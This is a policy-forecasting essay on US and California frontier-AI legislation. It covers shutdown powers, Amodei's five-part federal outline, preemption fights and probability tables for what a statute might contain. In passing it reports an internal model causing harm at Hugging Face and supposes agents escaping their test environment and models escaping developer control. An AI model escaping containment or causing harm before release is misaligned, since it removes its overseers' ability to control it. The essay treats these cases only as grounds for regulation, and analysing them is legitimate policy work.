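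Legislatures can also loosen a law after it has taken effect. Illinois limited damages under its biometric act sixteen years after passing it, and only after the courts had made the act extremely expensive. Florida removed the human-presence rule from its driverless car tests after four years.

California is moving toward stricter rules. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft rules that would revive parts of SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024. Those parts include a "kill switch" for dangerous models (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

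The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the resulting proposals, which would go well beyond SB 53. The state would set minimum safety standards instead of leaving them to each company, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Under present law, Bonta has to persuade a judge before he can stop OpenAI from testing models dangerously.

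These are still proposals. According to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026), Newsom said on December 1 that he would issue an order the following week to help agencies prepare for new laws, and that four lawmakers had drafted bills. The bills could take effect immediately if legislators passed them in a special session. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, is more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call one, and he has said he wants "real shutdown authority" in the law.

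## Forecasting the effect of a new AI statute

No US state yet gives a regulator the "real shutdown authority" that Becerra wants, which would let it order a company to stop training a frontier model, so there is no direct evidence of how developers respond to such a power. The longest comparable record is fifteen years of driverless car law, and experts disagree about what it means for AI models.

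### What carries over from cars to models

In his 2023 talk *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI*, Smith drew the lesson, among others, that existing law still matters. He then posed questions that any new rule has to answer: whether the developer must prove that a system is safe or the regulator must prove that it is dangerous, what happens when nobody knows, and whether the law should focus on the technology or the company. His answer to the last question, for cars, was "Companies drive vehicles." He also suggested that centralization may matter more than automation, which fits AI models well because one developer's mistake can reach all its customers at once.

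Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw a different lesson from cars in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, an April 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have set a federal framework for automated vehicles and preempted some state rules, but passed neither. Frazier and Thierer believe earlier deployment would have saved many lives. They cite more than 278,000 traffic deaths from 2018 to 2024, though they accept that the bills would not have prevented all of them. For AI, they want Congress to start by barring states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

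The essay overstates its historical case. By its own account, the 2017 bills covered only the design, construction and performance of vehicles and left road safety to the states. So New York's hand-on-the-wheel rule would probably have survived, as would Minnesota's uncertainty about who counts as a driver. Self-driving technology was also less ready than the essay implies, as Uber's fatal crash in Arizona showed in 2018.

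The division between federal rules for the product and state rules for its use could still suit AI. But the federal government lacks the kind of powers over AI models that it has over cars, so if Congress barred state rules before creating federal ones, only general law would remain.

Roads are public property and states license drivers, so a driverless car company has reason to worry when no law addresses its cars. An AI developer trains a model on private computers and needs no license. A statute that merely declares training lawful would therefore do almost nothing for the developer, while one that limits lawsuits could help it a great deal.

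A state's rules on driverless cars also apply only to cars driven in that state. Arizona could allow driverless taxis while other states watched, and a company that disliked California's rules could expand in Texas. An AI developer can release a model in every state on the same day and has little reason to train a separate version for each, so one large state's rule on training may work as a national rule. This is the best argument for Frazier and Thierer's position. The argument is weaker for rules about particular features, which companies can turn off for users in one state.

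A regulator can order unsafe cars off the road, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. A model can also cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's internal model did at Hugging Face. A law modeled on California's driverless permits would not address that danger if it applied only to public releases.

### Five questions, in order

1. What did general law already allow, forbid or leave uncertain? Utah's AI prescribing agreements widened what companies could do only because licensing law prohibited it.
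2. Does the statute require a permit, or may companies proceed until someone stops them? A permit requirement also depends on how quickly officials act, since California's driverless cars had to wait years for the state to write its rules.
3. Does it shield developers from claims, or displace other governments' rules? The savings clause needs careful reading, because the Supreme Court has let a federal car standard defeat a claim that such a clause seemed to protect.
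4. Who enforces it, and can they stop the conduct? New York City's bias audit law had small fines and let employers decide whether it covered them, and it changed little.
5. Who is lobbying for it, and how likely are legislators to amend it? A forecast made from the first draft is often a forecast about a law that will never exist.

A forecast starts with the baseline because the effect of every clause is measured against it. The politics come last because lobbyists care about particular clauses, and it is hard to guess which ones they will attack without working out what each would do.

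### Amodei's outline for a federal law

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for federal legislation on November 30, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that companies need to slow down, but he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the outline has five parts, and Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter *AI* that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

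- A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
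- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access an employee has.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- Models that reached certain levels of capability could not be trained or deployed without matching improvements in safety and security.

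All five parts of the outline restrict developers more than present US law does, and none lifts an existing prohibition. The state frontier statutes mostly require only publishing, reporting and audits, and California has had to sue OpenAI to challenge how the company tests models.

Its default rule is harder to classify. Under the power to block, a company may go ahead unless officials find an unacceptable risk. But a company that reached a capability threshold would have to show better safety before continuing, much as it would under a permit requirement. Smith's question about who has to prove what therefore has two answers in the outline, and a bill would have to reconcile them.

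The waiting period requires no proof from anyone. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls rules of this general kind speed limits and separates them from safety gates, which a company must pass before it continues, and from limits on inputs such as computing power. A speed limit avoids arguments about whether a model is safe, but officials would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. A company could respond by making many small improvements, none significant enough to trigger the waiting period.

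The outline offers developers no liability shield. Amodei wants existing injury law to continue and wrote that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further "in most areas". That would still allow some preemption, and Anthropic's earlier proposals suggest how much it could matter.

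Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that preemption should be "surgical". A confidential draft bill that it circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, would have displaced state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the main subjects of California's SB 53. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

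The two documents differ just as much on enforcement. Under the October draft, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a model. It would have needed to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evidence that a company's agents kept escaping their test environment might not have been enough. Amodei's November outline would have the government decide through an administrative process, which would probably be faster.

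The October draft also let evaluators register without a license. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said these evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. The November outline fixes this by calling for licensed testers.

Licensed testers and embedded evaluators would still need to be backed by penalties. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's September essay on the same subject because the AI industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself. His newsletter summary of the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), added that bank regulators have an effect only because they can impose serious penalties. The November outline partly addresses his objection by making outside scrutiny compulsory, but a bill would also have to set fines large enough to matter to companies of this size.

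### Who supports it

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI capabilities and shared safety standards on the day Amodei published his outline. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic makes a statute more likely, but it is also a reason to read the clauses skeptically. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A rule that binds every competitor hurts Anthropic much less than slowing down alone.

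Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and a spokesperson for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said AI would be a top priority. But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the administration would veto anything Congress passed, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Terry (2026) described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review.

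Republicans have not rejected every part of the idea, though. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block the release of some models, subject to challenge in court (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

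### What the statute would prohibit, shield and change

There is perhaps a 35% chance that Congress enacts binding safety duties for frontier developers by the end of 2027. Both parties have drafted bills and the largest developers want a law, but a bill needs either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. If the White House announced that it would sign a particular text, the estimate should rise well above 50%. The probabilities in the table assume that Congress enacts such a statute by that date.

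| Forecast | Probability | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers must assess risks and accept outside testing | 85% | A leading draft that lets companies test only themselves |
| The government can block a model's release | 60% | A committee text that drops the power or keeps it |
| The government can block training or internal use | 30% | Another serious incident involving an unreleased model |
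| Developers must wait at least 60 days before using a new model to improve the next | 20% | Other leading developers adopting a wait voluntarily |
| Developers get broad immunity from injury claims | 5% | A shield in a bill with sponsors from both parties |
| The statute displaces some state laws on frontier AI | 65% | The White House dropping its demand for preemption |
| A developer delays a release or training run by a month or more in the first year because of the statute | 40% | The final text on blocking powers and waiting periods |

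The estimates for prohibitions fall as the rules get stricter. Testing is the most likely requirement because nearly every proposal includes some form of it, and large developers already do a lot of testing. Legislators have found it harder to let officials stop a company from deploying a model. New York removed its ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, and Anthropic's October draft made blocking difficult. Power over training is even less likely, partly because officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

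The chance that Congress passes a statute by the end of 2027 that includes a power to block training is therefore about 10%. A disaster could raise it quickly. Leicht thinks frightened officials without a workable plan might shut down a lab or ban new models. A law passed in those circumstances could be much harsher than Amodei's outline.

Broad immunity looks unlikely because legislators have so far rejected it, Amodei opposes it, and Democrats want to expand developers' liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. A company might still get a narrow defense, such as protection from the statute's own penalties if it reports a violation promptly.

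Preemption is much more likely because opponents of regulation would get it in return for accepting a federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal from a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, and the Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws. A bill without preemption might pass a Democratic Congress, but Trump would have less reason to sign it. So a federal statute that could pass and be signed would probably override some state rules. If it replaced SB 53 with weaker duties, developers in California could have more freedom than they do now.

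Developers would probably comply with the testing and reporting rules, since the statute would cover only a few companies, all known to the regulator. The statute is less certain to delay development, because companies could keep training while meeting many of the requirements and could divide their improvements into smaller steps to avoid a waiting period.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, so a bill that covered only major new models would probably delay progress less. Lifland supports the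 waiting period but wants a longer one and an international agreement, because he thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risks very small.

Companies may also slow down without a statute. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November to at least January and paused general releases of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve. The company has also adopted a 14-day wait, during which its researchers may use a newly trained, frontier-advancing model to study safety but not to make later models more capable.

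Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. A short wait that applies to every new model can therefore slow progress more than a longer delay that happens once.

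There is perhaps a 65% chance that Anthropic will still observe a wait of at least 14 days at the end of June 2027, and a 30% chance that another leading developer will have publicly adopted one by then. Anthropic has tied its reputation to the wait, but Amodei calls it an experiment, and competitors can use their newest models for research immediately. If a rival took a clear lead and Anthropic kept waiting, both estimates should rise.
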